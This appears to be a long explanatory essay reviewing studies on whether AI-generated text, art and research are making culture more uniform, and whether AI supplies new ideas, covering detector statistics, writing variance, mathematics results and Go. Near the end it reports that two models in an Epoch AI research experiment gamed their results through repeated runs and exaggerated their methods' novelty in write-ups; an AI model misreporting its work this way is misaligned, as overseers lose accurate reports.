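Fortune's claim that a new article is now more likely to come from an AI than from a person is slightly too strong. In Graphite's data, AI articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, and then the numbers became roughly equal.

All these figures depend on software that guesses whether an AI wrote a text. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of AI pages that the detector catches and f the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, then:

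flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Visokay and colleagues measured the false-positive rate, f, on pages from before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of the older English-only pages and correctly flagged about 72.5% of fully AI-written English texts in tests. If it flagged 20% of a set of pages, the true AI-written share would be (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 23%. The full calculation uses a second detector for English and allows error rates to vary by type of page.

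The estimate for other languages is much less reliable. Open Pangram detected only 36% of AI texts in those languages, and the test texts came from models from about 2023. Visokay and colleagues estimated the AI share at 17% for pages with no English and 33% for pages only in English.

That 33% is more than three times the Pew figure for English pages, although both teams used Open Pangram on the same archive a month apart. Detection errors explain only a little of the gap. Pew didn't correct for them, but doing so with a false alarm rate of about 1% and the same 72.5% detection rate would raise its 10% only to about 13%.

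The choice of pages and settings probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues dropped any page with less than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the archive, and they set the detector's threshold differently. An estimate that between a tenth and a third of English pages were written at least partly with AI is therefore safer than either number.

The 35% for recent pages has a different weakness. According to Pew Research Center's notes on its method, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and these pages are not a random sample. Open Pangram and a commercial detector from the same company agreed on 96% of pages, according to the same notes, but two detectors that both classify most pages as human-written will often agree by chance. Their kappa score, which adjusts for this, was 0.61 out of 1. That implies chance alone would have produced agreement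 on about 90% of pages.

People may also see less AI text than these shares suggest. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier, which includes sites for hair salons and dog walkers, and on 11.6% in the highest, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The two lowest tiers account for about four fifths of the growth in AI text. It appeared on about 6% of government and university pages.

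The gap between supply and attention is much wider in music. The streaming service Deezer received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, or 34% of its daily uploads (Deezer, 2025). The share rose to 44% by April 2026 (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026) and passed half on peak days in June. Yet these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), which also classes up to 85% of those streams in 2025 as fraudulent. That would leave genuine listening at well under 1% of all streams.

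Detection errors matter little here if Deezer's own figures are right. The company reports missing 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 10,000 human tracks. But Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so their low share of streams partly reflects its policy. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that more than 42 million tracks have been excluded so far. The audience could be very different on a service that recommended them. Many listeners don't notice the AI tracks they already have. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, by Deezer's data, while 74% of streaming users think they have none.

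Researchers have no comparable web-wide estimate for images. Dolezal and colleagues call for one.

### Has writing become more alike?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely reported evidence on language, based on more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Its headline finding is that the variance of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50% when AI rewrote old texts. This variance measures how widely texts differ in features such as word rarity and sentence length. Because the figure comes from a rewriting experiment, it does not mean that online writing has lost up to half its variety.

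In the experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 each rewrite 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. When Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit posts, the variance fell by about half, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. But when it only corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, although this could be chance.

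Rewriting hardly changed what the texts meant, with 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites above 0.95. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that AI editing makes style more uniform, but little evidence that it does the same to ideas. Rewriting also made software about 6 percentage points less accurate at predicting writers' traits, such as age, personality and political affiliation, and rewritten texts more often looked like the work of older, male and politically liberal authors.

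To find out whether style had converged outside the laboratory, Sourati and colleagues calculated the monthly variance for three collections of real writing from January 2018 onwards. They then fitted this line, which can bend or jump at ChatGPT's launch:

variance = a + b × time + c × launch + d × time since launch

"Launch" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, and "time since launch" is 0 until the release. So b is the trend before the release, c is any sudden jump at the release and d is the change in the trend afterwards.

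| | Old trend (b) | Sudden jump (c) | Change in trend (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | −0.0008 | Not significant | −0.0014 |
| Stories on Reddit | Not significant | Not significant | −0.0021 |
| Local news on Patch | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 |

The abstracts were already becoming more similar in style before ChatGPT, and the variance fell almost three times as fast afterwards (−0.0022 compared with −0.0008). Comparing only 2018 with 2024 would make the whole decline look like an effect of AI.

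The Reddit stories are the clearest case because they showed no significant trend before ChatGPT's launch. The news result is less convincing because most of the change is a sudden drop at launch, when few local reporters could have been using ChatGPT, and the data end only a year later. USC News's *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (2026) reports that news writing was affected least, possibly because newsrooms already enforce a consistent style.

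Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written helped to predict later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts, using the previous five months of data, and for the Reddit stories, using the previous 20, but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because a 20-month window requires estimating about 40 numbers from about 60 usable months. Even a solid result would show only that changes in AI use came before changes in variance, and shifts in who posts on Reddit could produce the same pattern.

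Partial adoption makes such trends difficult to interpret. Suppose that a fraction f of writers use AI, that their texts have variance V₁, that everyone else's have variance V₀, and that the two groups' average complexity differs by D. Then:

total variance = f × V₁ + (1 − f) × V₀ + f × (1 − f) × D²

If V₀ is 1, V₁ is 0.65 and a quarter of writers use AI, the total falls to 0.91 when the two groups' averages are equal. If AI also raises complexity by one standard deviation (D = 1), the total rises to 1.10 because the two groups now write in different styles. When everyone uses AI, the total falls to 0.65. A community could therefore look more varied while AI use is spreading and still end up more uniform.

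None of this requires recycling. Each text could have passed through a chatbot once.

### Are AI's favourite words spreading?

Words are easier to trace than overall style. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the real ones. The sentences dated from 2020 and 2021. Each word's score was the logarithm of how much more often the model used it, with half a use added to both counts so that a word absent from the human endings still gets a finite score:

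score = ln((model uses + 0.5) / (human uses + 0.5))

In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones, a log ratio of ln(5180.5 / 16.5), or 5.75. Verbs with this meaning were also among the most overrepresented words in the model's endings in 23 of the other 33 languages. A likely reason is that the model carries over patterns of word choice it learned mostly from English.

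Juzek then checked how often real news articles used each language's 20 most AI-favoured words. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose in 26 of the 34 languages, and the average change across all 34 was a 15.1% increase. Their use rose by 25.5% in English but fell by 33.2% in Persian. Words that people and the model had used at equal rates became 4.5% less common. When Juzek tracked the top 50 AI-favoured words in each language instead of the top 20, the average increase was 9.9%.

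The mix of news sources changed from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this, so some of the differences between languages may be unrelated to AI. In the ten languages with records back to 2012, use of many of the tracked words had already been rising slightly. AI may therefore be speeding up a trend that human writers started, since models pick up word preferences from human text.

Articles can use "emphasize" more often without becoming more similar to one another. Juzek cites a study of English news in which Fitterer and colleagues found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

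Speech provides the closest thing to field evidence of recycling through human learning. Juzek cites studies by Yakura and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues that found a shift towards AI-favoured words in spoken English, including unscripted speech. In unscripted speech, the words must come from the speaker's own vocabulary, because the speaker isn't reading out a chatbot's answer. To show that speakers picked up these words from AI text, researchers would have to compare people who had read a lot of it with people who had not.

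### Has the range of ideas on the web shrunk?

Dolezal and colleagues measured meaning and style separately for English websites published in each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025. In months with more AI text, websites were more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47). The correlation for style was 0.24 and not statistically significant. The researchers also surveyed American adults, and more of them thought that distinct writing styles were disappearing (83%) than that the range of ideas was shrinking (61%), although the study found less evidence for the change in style.

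The style result conflicts less with the findings of Sourati and colleagues than it seems to. With only 33 months of data, a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a modest effect. The test also compared three-letter sequences, a different aspect of style from complexity.

The "semantic contraction" that Dolezal and colleagues report is less alarming than its name suggests. Pairs of AI websites had an average similarity in meaning of 0.0701, compared with 0.0526 for pairs of human ones. The AI figure is 33% higher, but both are close to zero because most pairs of websites have nothing to do with each other. If AI websites resemble human ones as much as human ones resemble one another, a web with 35% AI websites would have an average similarity of about 0.055, only 4% higher than an all-human web.

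AI websites may also be more alike because people use AI for certain kinds of site. If marketers generate thousands of pages about insurance and skincare, pages on the web will become more similar on average, even if people writing about other subjects are as original as before. Also, any two things that rose between 2022 and 2025 will tend to correlate from month to month, whether or not one caused the other.

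Some experiments suggest that changes in wording can carry over into opinions. Liu Xia (2026), in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes one in which researchers secretly instructed an autocomplete tool to favour or oppose social media. The tool influenced what people wrote, and its effect on their views lasted for weeks. In another, autocomplete suggestions made writing more alike among both Indian and American participants and made the Indians' phrasing more American. Accounts of festivals such as Diwali became more generic. These are effects of using AI directly, but they show why style and ideas may be hard to separate.

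### Art: more works and a lower average

Art is a better test of ideas because researchers can follow the same people before and after they adopt AI. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied over 4 million works by more than 53,000 artists on one online platform. Artists who adopted image generators produced about 25% more work, and their works became about 50% more likely to receive a "favourite" per view.

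Zhou and Lee measured the novelty of a picture's content (what it shows) separately from its visual novelty (how it looks at the level of pixels). After artists adopted AI, the average novelty of their content fell, but the content of their most unusual works became more novel. Visual novelty fell both on average and in the most visually unusual works.

Work can become more uniform on average while the number of new ideas grows, as in the library example at the start. Suppose an artist makes 100 pictures a year, of which 10 have a new subject. With AI she makes 125, but only 9% of them have new subjects. She now produces about 11 new ideas instead of 10, but viewers have to look through 114 ordinary pictures instead of 90 to find them.

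The 2025 follow-up, whose title ends "Hive minds or masterminds?", is about who adds these new ideas. If a few exceptional artists do, the supply depends on those artists keeping their skills, whereas many people each making more pictures could sustain it for longer through volume.

Zhou and Lee's data show the effects of adopting AI, but the artists chose for themselves whether to use it, and those already about to experiment with new subjects may have been the first to try it. The study also covers the early period of image generators, before artists could have spent years looking at one another's AI pictures, so it provides little evidence about recycling.

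### Science: fewer topics, but not fewer methods

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists who built on the same AI-assisted papers engaged less with one another's work.

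This is evidence about ideas rather than style, since the study compared what papers were about. It also points to an older trend, because the papers go back to 1980, and for most of that time "AI" meant programs that classify images or predict the shapes of molecules. These tools work best with plentiful data, which gives scientists who use them a reason to concentrate on the same well-measured subjects. Chatbots could also narrow science by giving everyone the same research idea, but this study cannot separate the two effects.

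Some of the evidence is specific to chatbots. The analysis of journal articles behind the "creativity scar" found that authors' papers had become more alike in content and language since ChatGPT's release. As with the websites, part of this increase in similarity could come from a change in which papers get written.

In one well-studied case, AI does not seem to narrow the choice of methods. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, drew on an earlier project in which 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They gave this task to two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

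| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models per team or run | 15.9 | 17.9 | 52.9 |
| Estimates that could not rule out zero effect | 58.5% | 60.8% | 76.8% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and that Claude Code exceeded it. Neither agent built a model identical to any human team's. But a run that tries 50 small variations of one method may be less varied than three teams with three different approaches, and Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs. Claude Code's estimates also varied significantly less than the human teams' for three of the seven outcomes, including housing and health.

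The agents' conclusions were easier to influence. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. If many scientists used agents with the same hidden slant, their published conclusions could converge even while their methods stayed diverse.

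The experiment gave every run the same question and data, so it did not test the choice of topics, where Hao and colleagues found the narrowing. Both results can be true if scientists study fewer subjects and analyse each one in more ways.

### Are people contributing less to shared knowledge?

Stack Overflow had been losing activity for years before ChatGPT arrived, so simply comparing activity before and after would exaggerate AI's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) instead compares it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions were less useful. Relative to these sites, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's launch.

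The comparison is much stronger evidence that AI caused the decline than the decline alone. Both experienced and new users posted less, and votes on the remaining posts showed no clear change in quality. The site therefore lost more than simple questions it could do without.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) uses a similar approach within a single site. Lyu and colleagues compared articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT could write on the same subject with articles that didn't. Among new and popular articles, those that resembled ChatGPT's writing lost more views and edits after its release. A general loss of interest in Wikipedia could not explain this difference.

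These studies show people asking a chatbot instead of a website. They are the closest field evidence for the assumption in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model that people stop adding to a common stock of knowledge because AI meets their own needs. But they count contributions without measuring how varied they are. A programmer who solves a new problem with a chatbot's help still learns something, but unless she publishes the answer, other programmers and future models can't learn it from her. The stock of public knowledge could therefore grow more slowly even if people know as much as before.

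### The case for resilience

On 1 September 2026, *Nature* published a feature, *Bland new world: is AI making us all think the same?*, about researchers' worry that AI is making culture and thought more uniform. Six days later, Liu Xia summarised it for Chinese readers. Much of the evidence in that summary comes from studies discussed above, including those by Wenger and Kenett and by Sourati and colleagues. The feature therefore reviews existing findings and should not count as further evidence for them.

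The summary also includes a more hopeful view from Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento. He points out that globalisation has reduced some large-scale measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, while new cultures have kept emerging on a small scale. Teenagers in two cities may now share a language, unlike their great-grandparents, but have slang and music that no earlier generation would recognise. Studies that track only what existed in 2022 could overstate the loss of diversity because they would miss anything that has emerged since.

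This is a serious objection to most of the evidence on uniformity. Average similarity across millions of websites could rise even while a few hundred small communities invent something new. But the pattern seen with globalisation may not repeat itself with AI. Satellite channels could spread foreign songs, but people also use chatbots to make new work. To test Acerbi's view, researchers would need to count new genres, words and customs as they appear and check whether the rate has changed since 2022.

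Liu Xia also reports that a growing number of people deliberately avoid words and phrases that sound like AI, out of a wish to be distinctive. Some data fit this. Juzek cites findings by Leiter and colleagues that the most notorious AI words may become less common once people start talking about them. The Pew data show a similar turn in 2026 for two habits associated with chatbots, but not for a third:

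| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI words, such as "tapestry" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |

The declines are small, and Bestvater and colleagues did not test why they happened. Writers may have started to delete these phrases, or newer chatbots may use them less often. The second explanation would not involve cultural resistance. Comparing only pages that people wrote without AI could tell the two explanations apart, but detectors have the most trouble classifying pages from which writers have removed all the usual signs of AI.

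Writers have a growing reason to avoid sounding like a machine. Visokay and colleagues describe how, in October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The story's author denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when the paper appeared. Such cases could push writers towards more personal styles, but they could also lead people who naturally write like a chatbot to change their style, which would remove some human variety.

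So far, people seem to avoid AI's favoured words one at a time. According to work by Geng and Poibeau that Juzek cites, the notorious words declined while others that AI favours kept spreading, perhaps because few readers recognise them as signs of AI. Ideas from AI are even harder to recognise. A novelist can easily search a draft for "tapestry", but if a chatbot gave her the plot, she has no similar way to check how many other writers received the same one.

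## Can AI supply enough new ideas to offset the loss?

AI now produces many new ideas in mathematics, where a computer can often check whether they work. There is much less evidence that it can do so in art or fiction, where people have to judge what is good. Whether new ideas can offset the loss also depends on how different they are from one another and how quickly copying removes existing ones.

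### What Peschl's argument denies

Peschl gives three reasons why he thinks AI's creativity has built-in limits. First, AI learns almost entirely from existing knowledge. Second, it creates by recombining existing concepts. He accepts this as a valid strategy but expects the results to stay predictable. Third, it doesn't engage with the world, which holds possibilities that nobody has written down. For example, a potter who notices that a glaze cracks in an interesting way has learned something that no text contained. Peschl warns in his 2024 paper that, in the worst case, recycling such outputs leads to stagnation.

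The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity in an essay for IAI. Peschl does not use these terms in his argument, but they help clarify what he denies.

| Kind of creativity | What it involves | Boden's example | Can AI do it, on Peschl's argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinational | Joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | Describing the heart as a pump | Yes |
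| Exploratory | Making something new within an accepted style | Another Impressionist painting | Yes, since it stays within what exists |
| Transformational | Changing a rule of the style | A Cubist face in profile with two eyes | No |

This implies stagnation only if combining and exploring eventually stop producing new ideas. A stock of 1,000 ideas contains 499,500 possible pairs, and every useful combination adds an idea that people can combine again. Most pairs are worthless, though, so the practical limit may be finding the good ones.

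Boden considers this the main difficulty for computers. She notes that evolutionary programs already transform their own rules through random changes, but they often need a person to pick out the valuable results. Her examples are joke generators and engine-design programs, not language models.

People also learn from the past and recombine what they know, so Peschl's argument that AI differs from people depends mainly on AI's lack of contact with the world.

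### Open problems solved in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the argument because an open problem is one that nobody has managed to solve with existing knowledge. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. According to *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026), which reports on the same analysis, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 of the top 300 problems in 2026, while people working without AI resolved seven.

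Counterexamples, which can come from trying many cases and getting lucky, seem to be a minority of AI's mathematical results. djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share for the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, where 78 results (21%) were counterexamples. The two counts probably overlap, so the second is only partly independent of the first.

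A general proof can still be unoriginal. One October result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the relevant zeros on a single line, and OpenAI's model proved that none lies beyond a certain distance from it. Leech and colleagues tentatively rate the proof's originality as low, because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But they also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without proving the full hypothesis. (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the company's Claude models the following month.) Recombining known methods can therefore produce results that experts did not expect, which counts against Peschl's claim that such results stay predictable.

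These counts measure answers to questions that people had already asked. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warns that AI is using up good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but few such problems lead to further insights. The supply of valuable results may therefore depend on who thinks of good new questions, and solving old ones faster does not show that AI can think of them.

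### How new was the unit-distance result?

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An AI answered the question in May 2026, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how.

A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 pairs at that distance. Erdős found more pairs with a square grid, because some distances occur in many directions. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², which, counting every order and direction, puts 16 grid points at a distance of √65 from any given point. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives almost every point in a large grid 16 partners, or nearly 8n pairs in total. Using 1,105 instead of 65 gives 32 partners but requires a larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

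Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs would be less than n raised to that exponent for large enough n.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this by treating the grid as the simplest member of a family. Each grid point (a, b) corresponds to a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. There are many richer number systems, called number fields, whose elements form grids in more dimensions. The construction projects a large block of such a grid onto the flat surface. The number system it uses also contains many numbers of length exactly 1, and adding one of them to a point gives another point one unit away.

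Suppose that a system of size f gives at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs (counting each pair twice), with B larger than A. Then:

number of pairs, counted twice ≥ n^(ln B / ln A)

If A were 100 and B were 110, the power would be about 1.02, however large f became. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, the power exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This excess would make no visible difference to any drawing, but it disproves the conjecture because it stays fixed as n grows.

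Mathematicians already knew how to build endless sequences of suitable number fields and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. They had also counted numbers of length 1 within a single field. One new step was to let the size of the field grow without limit in this problem. In Boden's terms, the result combines ideas from number theory and geometry and explores a generalisation of Erdős's grid. It overturned what most experts believed but did not change any rule of mathematics.

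Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation. He thinks people missed it because finding it required spending a long time on the problem, trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persisting with other number fields and knowing the relevant theory. He gives a "moderated yes" on whether the proof taught mathematicians something new. It showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than they suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

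Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to find it. In a simple version, the difficulty is 2^k + t, where k is the number of yes-or-no choices in the hints and t is the time needed to complete the proof with them. Without the hints, an expert might have to try every combination, or 1,024 for ten choices and about a million for twenty. The hint "Look for a counterexample" is only one choice, though a surprising one here.

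Gowers guesses that the full set of hints was fairly short, and shorter than the set needed for the human proof that solved a closely related problem about distances. But he says he lacks the background to assess the details, and he expects AI to solve problems that are harder to explain away. He would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals without hesitation.

A week later, researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to put the ideas in OpenAI's October papers to similar use if they come to understand them. In these cases, reusing AI output adds to the stock of ideas, but only if people or other AI systems do something new with it.

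### Inventing a training method

AI has done worse at inventing methods for its own field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a way of training language models. The target was to match the improvement from a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes.

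Sol's method achieved 35% of that improvement, or 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs, which made random variation look like progress, and both exaggerated in their write-ups how new their methods were. If nobody had checked, other researchers might have taken up old methods presented as new ones, which is close to what Peschl fears.

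The test covers only one invention, which Epoch AI chose from human successes. Many human projects fail too, and the comparison did not include a human team starting from the same point with the same computing budget. The experiment therefore shows that two models could not match one good human idea, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

Carrying out the idea was also difficult. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that had probably seen the human method in training, still failed to match its full improvement. In other cases, AI has been better at carrying out an idea than at having one. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a piece of scientific software more than 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

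### Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides a longer record of what people do after an AI surpasses them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a former world champion in March 2016, and other superhuman programs followed over the next year.

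To judge the quality of a move, the researchers asked a strong Go program for the best move in the same position and compared the chances of winning:

quality = 100% − (chance of winning after the program's move − chance after the player's move)

If the program's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52% of the time, the player scores 97%. The quality of players' moves improved comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply.

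Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence never seen in earlier games. A game with its first new sequence at move 10 scores 50, and one with its first at move 20 scores 40. Scores should fall over time because the record of known sequences keeps growing. They did at first, but rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared.

New moves also became nearly as good as familiar ones. Before 2016, they scored an average of 0.61 percentage points lower for quality, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.09 points.

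To test whether players were memorising the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record, dating them just before the change so that a memorised AI sequence would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty stayed almost the same. Quality and novelty also rose among moves that differed from the program's choice.

This is some of the best evidence that learning from AI can widen what people do. But all the players went through the change at about the same time, so something other than AI could have caused the extra novelty, a possibility the researchers leave open. Their measure also counts a small variation on a known opening as new and does not compare whole styles of play. Players could therefore depart from known openings earlier while becoming more alike in strategy.

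Go programs also differ from chatbots in where their ideas come from. Shin and colleagues note that programs trained by playing against themselves can find strong moves free of human bias. Peschl's first objection to generative AI, that it learns only from the human past, doesn't apply to these programs, because they learn from the rules of the game, which determine who won. But chatbots have one advantage as teachers. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now explain their choices in English, which could help people learn from surprising ones.

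### Why checkable answers matter

A reliable check makes rare ideas much more useful. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of a model's attempts contains an unusual idea that works. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − 0.999^k

If each independent attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a particular idea, the chance that a model produces it at least once is 63% in 1,000 attempts and more than 99% in 5,000. If a computer can check each attempt, the model can find the idea even if its output is repetitive. If preference tuning made successful attempts ten times rarer, the search would need about ten times as many attempts, but the model could still find the idea.

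Now suppose that the attempts are short stories and that a judge picks 90% of the excellent ones but also 10% of the rest. Out of 100,000 stories, 100 are excellent. The judge picks 90 of these and 9,990 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the chosen stories are excellent. Someone would still have to read about 10,000 stories to find the 90 excellent ones.

A proof checker also accepts any valid proof, however unfamiliar, but few people, Boden notes, immediately value work that breaks a rule. A reward model trained on the public's ratings when Cubism was new might have steered an image generator away from portraits with two eyes on one side of the face.

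The kind of check matters too. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents now make progress on AI research tasks when success is easy to verify. Epoch AI's task also had a score, but each attempt required an expensive training run, so the two models could not make thousands of attempts. Luck also affected the result, and the models exploited it. A proof checker gives a definite answer, usually with much less computation.

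Even fields where computers can check results need judgment about which results matter. A computer can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is worth caring about, which is why Tao worries about the supply of good problems.

### Can uniformity feed novelty?

Ghafouri argues in *The Variance Paradox* that ideas becoming more alike within each field can help people combine ideas from different fields. He reasons that specialists often cannot understand work in other fields, and that ideas spread between fields more easily when AI describes them in the same standard terms. For example, a team working on Alzheimer's disease might notice that an AI-generated compound shares a feature with one that another team's AI proposed for cancer. He expects diversity to fall at first and new combinations to appear later, but only if people treat AI outputs as raw material rather than finished answers.

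A rough calculation shows when this would work. Suppose two fields have 100 ideas each, which makes 10,000 possible pairs, and researchers notice 1% of them, or 100 pairs, because they understand both fields well enough. If uniformity leaves each field with only 60 ideas, 3,600 pairs remain, and researchers must notice more than 2.8% of them to come out ahead. In general, if a share s of the ideas survives in each field, the share of pairs that researchers notice must rise by a factor of more than 1/s². Ghafouri's theory is therefore more plausible for a mild loss of variety than for a severe one. If only a tenth of the ideas survived, researchers would have to notice 100 times as large a share of the pairs just to break even.

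The results in mathematics show that AI can connect distant fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says that AI solutions to two completely different problems used his favourite trick, which brings a construction from one branch of mathematics into others. He calls the solutions "deeply creative".

But this supports only half of Ghafouri's theory. The AI could use Sauer's trick because it had learned from many specialised papers, not because the fields had become more alike. If the specialists had all been working on the same few ideas, the AI would have had less to combine. Also, no person chose which fields to connect for the unit-distance proof, so people may not always need to curate the combinations when proofs can be checked.

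Even an AI that only imitates can raise diversity where there is little. Suppose that 95% of the songs in a small music scene follow one style and 5% follow another, so two songs picked at random differ in style 9.5% of the time. An AI trained on a wider range of music produces the first style 60% of the time and the second 40%. If it supplies half of the scene's songs, two songs picked at random differ 35% of the time. In a scene with ten equally common styles, including those two, the same AI, again supplying half the songs, would reduce the figure from 90% to about 80%.

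The numbers are invented, but the mechanism could help explain why AI ideas preserved variety in Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment and reduced it in Doshi and Hauser's.

### How many new ideas are enough?

The random-copying example of retraining above had no new ideas, so all variety eventually disappeared. Adding a small supply of them changes this. Suppose each round has N works, and each work either copies a random work from the previous round or, with probability m, contains a new idea. Let H be the chance that two works have different ideas.

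As in the retraining example, copying removes a share 1/N of the diversity each round, which is H/N. If two works would otherwise have matched, there is a chance of about 2m that one of them is new, so innovation adds about 2m(1 − H). Diversity settles where the two are equal:

H/N = 2m(1 − H), which gives H = 2Nm / (1 + 2Nm)

The table uses N = 1,000.

| Innovation rate (m) | New ideas per round (Nm) | Long-run diversity (H) |
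|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.91 |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.00025 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the innovation rate from 0.0005 to 0.00025 lowers diversity from 0.50 to 0.33, whereas halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 makes little difference. The change is also slow. In the first case, diversity would still be 0.48 after 100 rounds, so researchers might not notice the decline in a study lasting a few years.

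AI could make up the first loss with one new idea every four rounds, among 4,000 works. This is harder than it seems because the formula assumes that every new idea differs from all the others. If a thousand writers get the same new plot from a chatbot, they add only one idea. Separate AI systems may also reach the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini that worked on the unit-distance problem without internet access and independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. This is weaker evidence about stories, because people also often make the same discovery independently and a hard problem may have only a few good solutions.

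The formula also assumes that people and AI copy every idea equally readily. If each round of AI rewriting reproduced an unusual idea only 95% as often as an average one, after 100 rounds it would have 0.6% of the copies expected under equal copying. Maintaining the same diversity would then require a much larger supply of new ideas. But a useful idea can also spread faster than chance. Henrich's model includes this kind of selection because people copy the most skilled, whereas the formula doesn't account for an idea's quality.

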